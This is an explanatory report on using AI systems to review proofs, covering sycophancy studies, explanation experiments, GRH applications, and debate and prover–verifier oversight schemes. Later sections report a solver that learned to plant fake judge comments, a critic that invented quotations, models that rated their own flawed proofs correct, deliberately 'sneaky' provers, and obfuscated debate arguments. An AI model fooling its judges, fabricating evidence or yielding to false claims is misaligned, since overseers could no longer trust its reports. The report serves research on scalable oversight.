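| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% |

In August, GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement in 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 of them and said in the other 91 that it could not prove it. At the other end of the table, Gemini 4 Argon averaged about 1.2 points out of 3 in October, so it must have scored 0 or 1 on at least 40% of its responses. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and general mathematical ability is a poor guide to it, since Gemini 4 Argon did better than Claude Opus 5.5 on the platform's September and October questions that ask for a final answer.

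These results may slightly overstate how well the models answer reviewers' questions. BrokenArXiv asks a model to *try* to prove a statement, which makes it easier to admit failure than if the question assumed the statement was true. Dekoninck and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't test follow-up questions, and a reviewer usually asks several.

The evidence on longer conversations is mixed. Queen and Zou retested 50 well-known findings about language models and report that newer models have largely stopped abandoning correct answers when challenged. But in *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, Huang (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who kept arguing for up to 25 turns, and all seven models tested gave in more often as the conversation went on. The results probably differ because most earlier tests challenged a model only once or twice. When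 models showed their working, it often still contained the correct position even when they conceded the point in their final answer.

*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which users repeated false claims, such as that a square has five sides. Seven models agreed in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, and some switched back and forth. Neither study was about explaining proofs, and a model would probably agree more readily with a false claim about an obscure lemma than with one about squares.

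If the AI changes its answer under pressure, the reviewer can ask again in a new conversation, using neutral wording. "Does the proof need k to be positive, and if so, where?" is better than "Why must k be positive?" The reviewer should also avoid revealing which answer they hope for. Queen and Zou found that one form of sycophancy, praise that follows the user's preference, has become stronger in newer models.

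### Whether explanations help people understand

Few studies have tested whether AI explanations help people understand mathematics, and those that come closest involved students or high school graduates, not professional reviewers. The study most relevant to proofs is by Kambhamettu and colleagues, who tested their interactive system on 16 computer science undergraduates. Each student spent 15 minutes studying one pair of theorems with the system and 15 minutes studying another pair with ordinary written proofs and Google's Gemini chatbot. The students later answered questions from memory. The questions were based on the model by Mejía-Ramos and colleagues.

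Students scored an average of 2.59 out of 3 with the interactive proofs and 1.67 with the chatbot. An instructor who did not know which tool the students had used preferred the descriptions they wrote after using the interactive proofs in 77.5% of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90% for the other. But the students were equally good at putting scrambled proof steps in order with either tool.

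One question asked students how the theorem that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square might generalise. A typical student who had used the interactive proof realised that if the spacing between the four numbers changes, the added constant must change too. For numbers two apart, the constant is 16, as in 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 = 121 = 11². A typical chatbot user kept the constant as 1, which in this example gives 106, not a square.

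Gemini had given correct answers in pilot tests, so the students probably did worse with it because of how they used it. They asked fewer than three questions on average. The comparison still favours the new system somewhat, because several of the questions used to compare the two were about examples and dependencies, which the new system was designed to show. No group studied without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the chatbot helped.

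People can also feel that they understand without being any better at spotting mistakes. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge AI answers to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers and earned more for judging correctly.

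| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

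People found the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but a language model had written it afterwards, so it did not show that process. People also accepted the most wrong answers with it. Palod and colleagues call such explanations "persuasive but not informative". Their results are slightly more favourable than that description, because the one-sided argument increased acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. Overall, people judged 58.3% of answers correctly with it and 53.8% with no explanation, when guessing would give 50%.

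The group given arguments for and against did best, judging 60.4% of answers correctly and accepting the fewest wrong ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap on these between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven answers and could easily be chance. Asking for both sides takes a reviewer almost no effort, so it is worth doing even on weak evidence.

Outside mathematics, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that AI-written explanations of charts about an AI system's decisions raised people's sense of understanding and their trust. Both results are self-reported, so they cannot show whether people understood the charts any better. Kambhamettu and colleagues mention an older example from mathematics, e-Proofs, which were annotated videos that students liked but that did not measurably improve their comprehension.

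### A short protocol of questions

A reviewer can test an AI system's answers and their own understanding in the same session:

1. Give the AI the written proof and the Lean code. Ask it to quote a line for every claim it makes about either, and to say when a reason is its own and not the proof's.
2. Ask a few questions with known answers, such as how the code defines "odd" or what happens when n = 5. Include one with a false premise, such as why k must be positive.
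3. Ask where the proof uses each assumption, and for an example that fails without it. Delete the assumption and recompile, then compute the example.
4. In a new conversation, supply a copy of the written proof with a planted error and ask the AI to explain the altered step. For n² − 1, change 4k(k + 1) to 4k(k − 1). A good answer will object that when n = 3, k is 1, so the new expression is 0 but n² − 1 is 8. Ask about an unaltered step as well, in case the AI objects to everything.
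5. Ask for a generalisation. Try it on several small numbers, then ask for a Lean proof.
6. Ask for the key idea, with arguments for and against. Treat the answer as an opinion, which a second AI system or a specialist can contest.
7. Close the conversation and explain the step from memory. Then work out what the proof predicts for a new example and compute it.

The last step follows Klowden and Tao, who regard the ability to explain and defend a proof as a sign of real understanding. It also helps identify readers who found the explanation convincing but did not understand it.

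A single planted error is a weak test, because an AI system that misses 30% of such errors will still catch it 70% of the time. The same system will catch all five of five planted errors only about 17% of the time. The planted errors should also be about as subtle as the ones the reviewer is worried about. If the system explains a false step as if it were true, it may do the same elsewhere in the proof, so the reviewer should then rely only on answers that a machine has checked.

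## Finding applications of a proof

A mathematician can apply a proof by using the theorem it establishes or by reusing its method. Using the theorem requires only its exact statement, so a reviewer who has never read the Alpöge–Claude proof can safely deduce new facts from GRH. Reusing the method requires some understanding of why the proof works. An AI system that borrows an idea from the proof has to build a new proof around it, and somebody has to check the new proof from the start.

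### What GRH adds to primality testing

Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers uses only the statement of the generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH). For an odd number n, the test halves n − 1 until the result is an odd number d. It then takes a base a between 1 and n and computes the remainders when a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d) and so on are divided by n, stopping before the exponent reaches n − 1. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither happens, n is composite, and a is called a witness.

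For n = 2047, d is 1023 and each base has only one remainder to compute. Base 2 gives 1, so 2 is not a witness. Base 3 gives 1565, so 3 is a witness that 2047 is composite (it equals 23 × 89).

Trying every base up to n would take far too long, but Eric Bach showed in 1990 that if GRH is true, every odd composite n has a witness below 2(ln n)². Some nontrivial Dirichlet character modulo n equals 1 at every base that is not a witness, and GRH implies that this character differs from 1 at some number below that bound. For n near 10¹⁸, ln n is about 41.4, so testing the bases up to about 3,400 shows whether n is prime. Since November 2026, this bound no longer depends on an unproved hypothesis.

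The gain is modest. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a different test that doesn't need GRH and always finishes in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. That power is roughly 4 for Miller's test and 6 for the best version of the 2002 test. In practice people rarely need either guarantee. Computer searches have shown that Miller's test is correct for every n up to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ if it uses the nine primes up to 23 as bases. For the much larger numbers in cryptography, 40 random bases miss a composite with probability below 1 in 10²⁴.

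OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, released in October, had already given weaker forms of many consequences of GRH. It shows that no Dirichlet L-function has a zero with real part above 7/8. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that in a sense most consequences of RH already follow from it (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026). But the resulting bounds are weaker. In Miller's test, the bound on the smallest witness would grow like the eighth power of ln n, which is about 9 trillion for n near 10¹⁸. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer see no practical use for the October theorem because randomised tests are already fast (*On mass-produced math*, 2026).

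Older conditional theorems may be a better place to look. In 1997 Deshouillers, Effinger, te Riele and Zinoviev completed a proof that GRH implies that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The encyclopedia article *Generalized Riemann hypothesis* describes Harald Helfgott's later proof, which does not assume GRH, as not yet verified. Now that GRH has been proved, the 1997 argument establishes the result independently of Helfgott's.

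### Two hypotheses called GRH

A number g is a primitive root modulo a prime p if its powers leave every nonzero remainder when divided by p. For example, 2 is a primitive root modulo 5, because its powers leave 2, 4, 3 and 1, but not modulo 7, where they leave only 2, 4 and 1. Emil Artin conjectured in 1927 that every whole number except −1 and the squares is a primitive root for infinitely many primes. Christopher Hooley proved this in 1967, assuming "GRH". An AI system that searched for theorems with that assumption might wrongly report that Artin's conjecture now follows from the Alpöge–Claude proof.

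Johnston and Naik (2026) note in *The least prime with a given primitive root* that Hooley assumed the hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions. Each of these functions belongs to a number field, which is a number system made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions. Some Dedekind zeta functions are products of Dirichlet L-functions. For example, if the added root is √−3, the Dedekind zeta function is ζ(s) · L(s, χ₃), where χ₃ is the character from the earlier example, so the Alpöge–Claude theorem covers it. Most of the fields in Hooley's proof have zeta functions that are not products of this kind.

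The number 2 is not a primitive root modulo a prime p if p leaves remainder 1 on division by 3 and 2 is a cube modulo p. This happens for p = 31, because 4³ = 64 = 2 × 31 + 2, but not for p = 7, where the only nonzero cubes are 1 and 6. Hooley had to count such primes. Dirichlet L-functions sort primes by their remainder on division by some fixed number, but no such remainder determines whether 2 is a cube modulo p. The Dedekind zeta function of the field generated by the three cube roots of 2 contains this information.

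The mistake is easy to make because sources use the names differently. *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) uses "generalized" for Dirichlet L-functions and "extended" for Dedekind zeta functions. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Riemann hypothesis, generalized* uses "generalized" for both and mentions "extended" as a name for the Dirichlet case, so a search for "ERH" can also return results about the wrong hypothesis.

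A single paper can need both versions of GRH. Johnston and Naik assume GRH to show that, for almost every g that Artin allowed, the smallest prime with g as a primitive root is at most (ln |g|)^3.44. Two of their lemmas need only the Dirichlet version, which gives estimates for character sums and for primes with a given remainder. Another needs the Dedekind version, because it uses a theorem about how primes behave in larger number fields. The main result is therefore still conditional, although parts of its proof no longer are.

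Axiom Math has since proved the extension for two kinds of number field, totally real fields and CM fields, in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (29 November 2026). Totally real fields come from polynomials whose roots are all real, and CM fields come from totally real ones by adding the square root of a suitable negative number. The equation x³ = 2 has one real root and two complex ones, and the field containing all three is neither totally real nor CM, so Axiom's theorem doesn't supply Hooley's assumption either.

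Artin's conjecture itself could be proved without this. OpenAI's *Primitive roots for every admissible integer base*, dated 4 October, instead uses a much weaker fact about zeros that OpenAI's model could prove. Artin predicted both that infinitely many primes have a given admissible base as a primitive root and what share of all primes they make up, so a reviewer who wants to use the result still has to read its exact statement to see what it covers.

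### How AI systems search for applications

One approach is to search the literature for theorems that assume the new result. A theorem search engine stores a description of each theorem as a list of numbers, and similar statements get similar lists. This lets it find relevant theorems that are worded differently. But the two versions of GRH will also have very similar lists, so a language model then has to read the candidates and compare their assumptions with the new theorem.

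A second approach is to look for proofs that use a weaker fact and replace that fact with the new one. *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026) originally relied on an older estimate of how many zeros certain functions can have. Replacing that estimate with a new theorem that rules out zeros in a whole region improved two of its results and required no knowledge of the new theorem's proof.

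The third approach is to give an AI system a list of open problems and let it try the new result on each. Success rates for this approach are hard to find, but there are figures for AI attempts on open problems in general. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Tony Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's model on 700 Erdős problems listed as open, from a large collection of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The team resolved or made progress on 13. In 8 cases the solution was already in the literature, and only 5 seemed to be new, less than 1% of the total. Finding the existing solutions was still useful, because nobody had updated the list.

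OpenAI's October release had a higher success rate, with 372 results from about 4,000 problems (9%). According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. The company withdrew three papers and had repaired 14 other proofs by 10 October.

The release also shows how an AI system can apply its own theorems. Leech and colleagues count four other papers in the release that cite the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether an algorithm can decide if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The release's 62-page proof about this problem depends on two other new results from the release, which increases the risk of error. If each of the three papers independently had a 90% chance of being right, the final proof would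 have only a 73% chance of being sound.

### Carrying a method to a new problem

The Alpöge–Claude proof grew partly out of the method of an earlier AI proof, which rules out Siegel zeros (hypothetical zeros of L-functions very close to 1). OpenAI's release included that proof in a paper dated 1 October. Its theorem was redundant, because the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in a paper dated one day earlier, also rules out Siegel zeros. Someone looking for applications of the theorem would have had no reason to keep the proof.

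Alpöge recognised the argument as a version of one that Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s to bound the number of solutions of an equation modulo a prime. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero of high order, or "multiplicity", at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros counted with multiplicity, so if every solution is a zero of multiplicity 10, there are at most 10 solutions. OpenAI's argument had no such multiplicity, and there is no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Working with Claude, Alpöge found a substitute in the long chains of theta lifts mentioned earlier. Alpöge saw the analogy with Stepanov's argument, and Claude suggested making the chains about √x links long.

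AI did more of the work in the sequels to the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's work on Artin's conjecture had excluded zeros with real part above 1 − 10⁻⁶ for L-functions over certain number fields. *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Dean Cureton and Thorner, 2026) followed the same strategy for every number field. It excluded zeros with real part above 1 − 1/6000, and a second version lowered the limit to 31/32. The provenance statement credits Axiom's AI system, AxiomProver, with the proofs and the Lean code that checks them, but doesn't record who chose the problem. The paper's label on Hexagon, the website that hosts it, gives the level of human understanding as "some parts".

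Eight days after Cureton and Thorner's first version, *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions* (Liu, 2026) lowered the limit for all number fields to about 0.8749. Liu combined their strategy with a sharper estimate that Xu and Sang had developed for one field. OpenAI's Codex helped search for better bounds, and Claude helped audit the text. The Lean version was still in progress, so this limit had less support than the limit of 31/32.

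People have also improved an AI's proof to get a stronger result on the original problem. The unit-distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about it by finding arrangements with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs for some positive number δ, but did not give a value for δ. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, refined the proof and showed that δ can be 0.014. Liam Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a different Erdős problem, which was 60 years old, by a method that nobody had thought of. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that experts believe the method may have further uses, but these are not yet established.

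Expectations for the Alpöge–Claude method are at a similar stage. Alpöge predicted in the announcement that the method would eventually prove the hypothesis for all Dedekind zeta functions, and Axiom's theorem confirmed part of that prediction nine days later. Torres records that the number theorists Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano have discussed what the ideas could lead to if the proof held. Aaronson expects that distilling them will take years. Anyone who wants to reuse the method will probably need its main estimate, which the written accounts don't yet fully explain.

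Axiom's paper contains both kinds of application. It adapts the Alpöge–Claude method, which required a new argument, and uses the 31/32 limit as a finished theorem. It takes three more theorems from the literature without reproving them. Lean has checked only that the main results follow from those three, so the main results are less secure than the Alpöge–Claude theorem, which doesn't depend on theorems that Lean hasn't checked.

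### Checking a proposed application

A reviewer should first compare a paper's assumptions word for word with the formal statement. The AI system can help by quoting where the paper defines its hypothesis and everywhere the proof uses that hypothesis, and by listing the functions that each use concerns. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) already does much of this. It defines GRH as a claim about every Dirichlet L-function and identifies which of the five theorems in the Alpöge–Claude code state it. It also explains that the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker because that hypothesis does not locate the zeros with real parts between ½ and 7/8.

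Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* reports that, as of 26 November, the Lean communities had certified only RH, so an application of GRH should cite the checks by Sutherland and Rubinstein, which covered all five theorems.

The next check is to have an AI system prove the corollary in Lean with the theorem as an assumption. Here is the earlier example that the squares of two odd numbers differ by a multiple of 8:

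```lean
import Mathlib

example (main : ∀ n : ℤ, Odd n → 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1)
    (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) : 8 ∣ a ^ 2 - b ^ 2 := by
  have h := dvd_sub (main a ha) (main b hb)
  have e : a ^ 2 - 1 - (b ^ 2 - 1) = a ^ 2 - b ^ 2 := by ring
  rwa [e] at h
```

The assumption `main` is the theorem about n² − 1. To apply it to b, the code has to supply `hb`, the fact that b is odd. If the AI system had overlooked that condition, the proof would not compile. Similarly, Lean would reject the use of a theorem about Dirichlet L-functions where the argument needs one about Dedekind zeta functions, whatever the theorems are called. The reviewer then replaces `main` with the proved theorem and runs Comparator on the result, with a challenge file that states the corollary. This check also catches any extra assumption the AI system added to make the proof easier.

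If the whole derivation is too long to formalise, the author can at least state which outside results it uses. *Irreducibility Testing of Sparse Polynomials over Integers is NP-hard* (2026) names Cureton and Thorner's 31/32 limit as an external theorem, specifies the version of their paper, and explains that the result would be conditional without that theorem. The rest of the paper could still be wrong even if the theorem is correct. The full title also claims a probabilistic polynomial-time method. If both claims apply to the same problem, every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. That would be far more surprising than the external theorem, so a referee should concentrate on those two claims.

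Finally, the reviewer should have the AI system search for prior work, because a Lean proof of a corollary is no evidence that the corollary is new. The system should search for the exact wording, equivalent statements and special cases, and quote whatever it finds. It should also note the date of any statement that a problem is open, because such statements can be out of date. For example, Johnston and Naik's paper of 7 October describes the unconditional version of Artin's conjecture as unknown, although OpenAI's paper about it is dated three days earlier.

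## Having AI systems challenge each other's explanations

Lean cannot check an AI system's prose explanation of why a proof works, although it can check a corollary. A second AI system can instead challenge the explanation, so that the reviewer only has to settle the points on which the two disagree. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a weak checker can verify claims made by a stronger party. Their results help show where this approach should work for proofs and where it should fail.

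### Conviction without understanding

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker checker of a claim. It must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the checker of any true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the checker of a false claim except with a small probability.

For example, take two networks of six numbered points. In the first, lines join the points in a ring: 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–1. In the second, they form two triangles, one on points 1, 2 and 3 and the other on 4, 5 and 6. The prover claims that no renumbering of the points turns one network into the other. The checker tests the claim as follows:

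1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose a network, renumbers its points at random and sends the prover the resulting list of lines.
2. The prover answers "first" or "second".
3. They repeat this 20 times, with a new coin toss and a new renumbering each time.

If the claim is true, the prover can always answer correctly. For instance, the list 1–4, 4–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–5, 5–2 forms two triangles, so it came from the second network. If the claim were false, shuffled copies of the two networks would look alike and the prover could only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million.

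The checker learns nothing about why the networks differ, because the only answers are "first" and "second" and the checker already knew which was right. With six points anyone can see the reason, but the same test works for networks far too large for the checker to compare alone. A formal proof can be seen as a conversation with one message, in which the prover sends the code and the kernel accepts or rejects it. Like the network test, it can convince a reviewer that a result is true without explaining why.

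### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One system defends an argument and another challenges it, narrowing the dispute until a human judge can settle it.

Suppose the defender claims that 3⁸ ends in 51. It started from 1 and multiplied by 3 eight times, keeping only the last two digits each time, and got 3, 9, 27, 81, 43, 39, 17 and 51. In each round, the challenger looks at the result in the middle of the disputed part.

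| Disputed steps | Middle result | Challenger's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 81 after step 4 | Accepts it, so the error is in steps 5 to 8 |
| 5 to 8 | 39 after step 6 | Rejects it, so the error is in steps 5 and 6 |
| 5 and 6 | 43 after step 5 | Accepts it, so the error is in step 6 |

The judge only has to work out that 3 × 43 is 129, which ends in 29, not 39, and doesn't need to know that 3⁸ is 6,561.

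Each round halves the dispute, so even a huge argument needs few rounds. Since 2²⁵ is about 33.6 million, 25 rounds are enough to narrow the 17.4 million lines of the Alpöge–Claude proof to a single line. The compact edition's 76,000 lines of code would take 17 rounds, only eight fewer. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies more generally how many bits of a debate the judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, and finds that the number can be very small.

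The Lean code doesn't need to be debated, because the kernel checks every line. Debate would be more useful for a prose version. If each round halved the disputed text, 18 rounds would narrow 250,000 pages to about one. But prose is harder to halve than a calculation, because the defender has to state exactly what the argument has established by its midpoint. The challenger also has to know which half contains the error, which in the example it could find by redoing the multiplications.

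### When nobody can find the error

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even though both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution.

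Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime without finding a factor, as Miller's test did for 2047. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but there is no publicly known fast way to find the factors, so the challenger cannot say which. Splitting the range further leaves the challenger with the same problem.

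The judge sees much the same thing in the reverse case, where an honest debater gives a long, correct argument and a dishonest challenger says it probably contains an error somewhere. In both cases, almost every step the judge inspects will be right. Barnes and Christiano accept that a judge could learn to distrust the factoring argument, because factoring is known to be hard. But they could construct less obvious versions for every physics question they were studying.

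A debater can choose a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being false if the main answer is wrong. After doing this many times, a debater with a wrong answer probably has several false claims to build on, without knowing which ones are false.

If the challenger cannot find the error in an argument, it can only inspect randomly chosen parts. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can then trust an argument only if it is fairly short, or if it would take many errors to overturn it. A long mathematical proof meets neither condition, because one false step can invalidate it.

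### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires the challenger to find the error. The defender, now called the prover, splits its claim into parts. The challenger, now called the estimator, only estimates how likely each part is to be true. The prover then chooses a part and labels its estimate too high, too low or about right. They repeat this process on the chosen part until they reach a claim that a human can judge directly. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and earns more when the errors are larger.

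Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither system can identify which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a part and challenges the 90% as too low, it will usually be right, but it gains little because the estimate was off by only 10 percentage points. If it hides an error the same way in the next round, the estimate is off by only about one point.

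Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average without vastly more computing power. The extra computation grows exponentially with the number of parts each claim is split into, so that number has to stay small. An honest prover can also win, but only if it knows the answers to the parts and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts can cause only small changes in the probability of the whole. The estimator can defeat a correct argument if it is unstable.

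The claim that most studies support a drug can be stable. If 60 out of 90 studies support it, at least 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong for the claim to be false. In that case, a judge who checked one of the 60 at random would have at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error. A proof is much less stable because every step has to be right.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version in which the challenger either objects that an argument depends too heavily on individual parts or picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. Its chance of picking a false part is at least 1 in ρ, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. For the drug studies, ρ is 4. For a claim that needs all of its n parts to be true, ρ is n.

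Halving a proof gives ρ = 2 in every round. After 25 rounds, the guaranteed chance of reaching an error is only 1 in 2²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million. The reviewer would have to judge millions of steps to be reasonably sure of finding an error, which is no better than reading the whole proof. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better if it learns about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Their version still improves on the earlier one, because its guarantee holds for each question and not just on average, and because honesty is the best strategy whatever the other system does.

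Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that mathematical proofs probably depend too precisely on each step for debate to work well. They suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for less exact ones. A reviewer could likewise save debate for questions about a proof that Lean cannot settle, such as which lemma contains the main idea.

Their own paper shows how easily an error can survive in a written proof. In an earlier version, the definition of stability caused a mistake in the main theorem. A version dated July 2026 explains that three of the authors found and corrected it.

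### Experiments with debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on non-experts, using questions about unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half the participants started with a mistaken view of the topic. After participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, though more than four in ten still chose the wrong one. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong, the share who chose correctly went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

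Results were mixed when AI models acted as judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

A reviewer of a proof can usually see the whole argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this situation with programming problems and logic puzzles. A weaker model judged a stronger model's answers with or without a critic. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, where the judge accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

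Adversarial argument may also be hard for a weak judge to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement together. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but two groups of stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A reviewer who cannot compare two AI systems' arguments could therefore ask them to agree on exactly where they differ.

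### Training models to write checkable solutions

Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong ones, that a much smaller verifier model rated as correct. They then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution before starting the next round.

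"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" compares prover–verifier training with training a model only to get the right answer. When the model was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them. With prover–verifier training, the contractors became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were about as easy to judge as those the model wrote before this training, and more of them were right.

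This training led to a lower score than training for correct answers alone could achieve. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the scores at 60% and 80%, respectively. The contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, although this result came from a pilot study with design flaws. Checking a school problem for 45 seconds is also very different from a specialist's work on a research paper.

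Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form that a verifier can check. They tested small language models on 1,024 school problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
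| One model trained by a method similar to the 2024 one | 22.3% |

The translator preserved almost all of the solver's accuracy, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. They also call a translation "faithful" if it reaches the same final answer, so, as with translations into Lean, a "faithful" translation could still use a different method or hide an error in the original.

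In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to complete proofs. They trained a verifier to match experts' marks. The verifier could earn full reward for giving a faulty proof the right mark even if it invented the fault, so they trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults existed. With the meta-verifier's feedback, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, although the meta-verifier itself gave those scores.

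They then rewarded a proof-writing model both for its proofs and for assessing them accurately. The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, with experts checking the proofs. But in those attempts, one model both wrote and checked the proofs. The results show that this kind of training can help produce correct proofs, but they don't show that a weaker reader can follow them.

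### Persuasion and misleading accounts

When a system is rewarded for convincing a judge, exploiting the judge's weaknesses may be easier than being right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) reports this problem in a model that learned to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its answers. The solver began to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as its checks became more superficial.

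Adding a critic reduced the problem. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the known answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued with the critic, but declined without it. These figures count correct final answers, so some of the reasoning behind them may have been wrong.

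In early tests, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues limited its word count. When they used a weaker judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solver's work. A reviewer can easily check quotations by searching for them in the proof. Training a critic to convince the judge of the truth, whether the solver was right or wrong, was slow.

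Shao and colleagues found another kind of misleading account. Before they rewarded their model for assessing its work accurately, it tended to label its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier could easily find the flaws. Both experiments show that a model's confidence in its own work is poor evidence that the work is correct. Neither shows that the models intended to deceive anyone, or that a commercial model will do the same when a reviewer asks about a proof.

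An explanation whose steps are all valid can also be misleading. Barnes and Christiano point out that even an honest debater may need to give an argument different from the reasoning that led it to the answer, because the judge lacks the concepts to follow that reasoning. If a reviewer asks how an AI system found a proof, a clear and correct argument may not answer the question.

### Critics that make the same mistakes

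Debate works only if the challenger can detect the defender's errors. In the 2024 experiment, a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power became harder to fool over successive rounds, but a verifier as large as the prover did not. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it.

Using a different model to challenge an explanation helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were especially likely to make the same errors if they came from the same developer, shared a base model, or were highly accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*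 (2026), even a different kind of automated judge shared many of the language models' errors.

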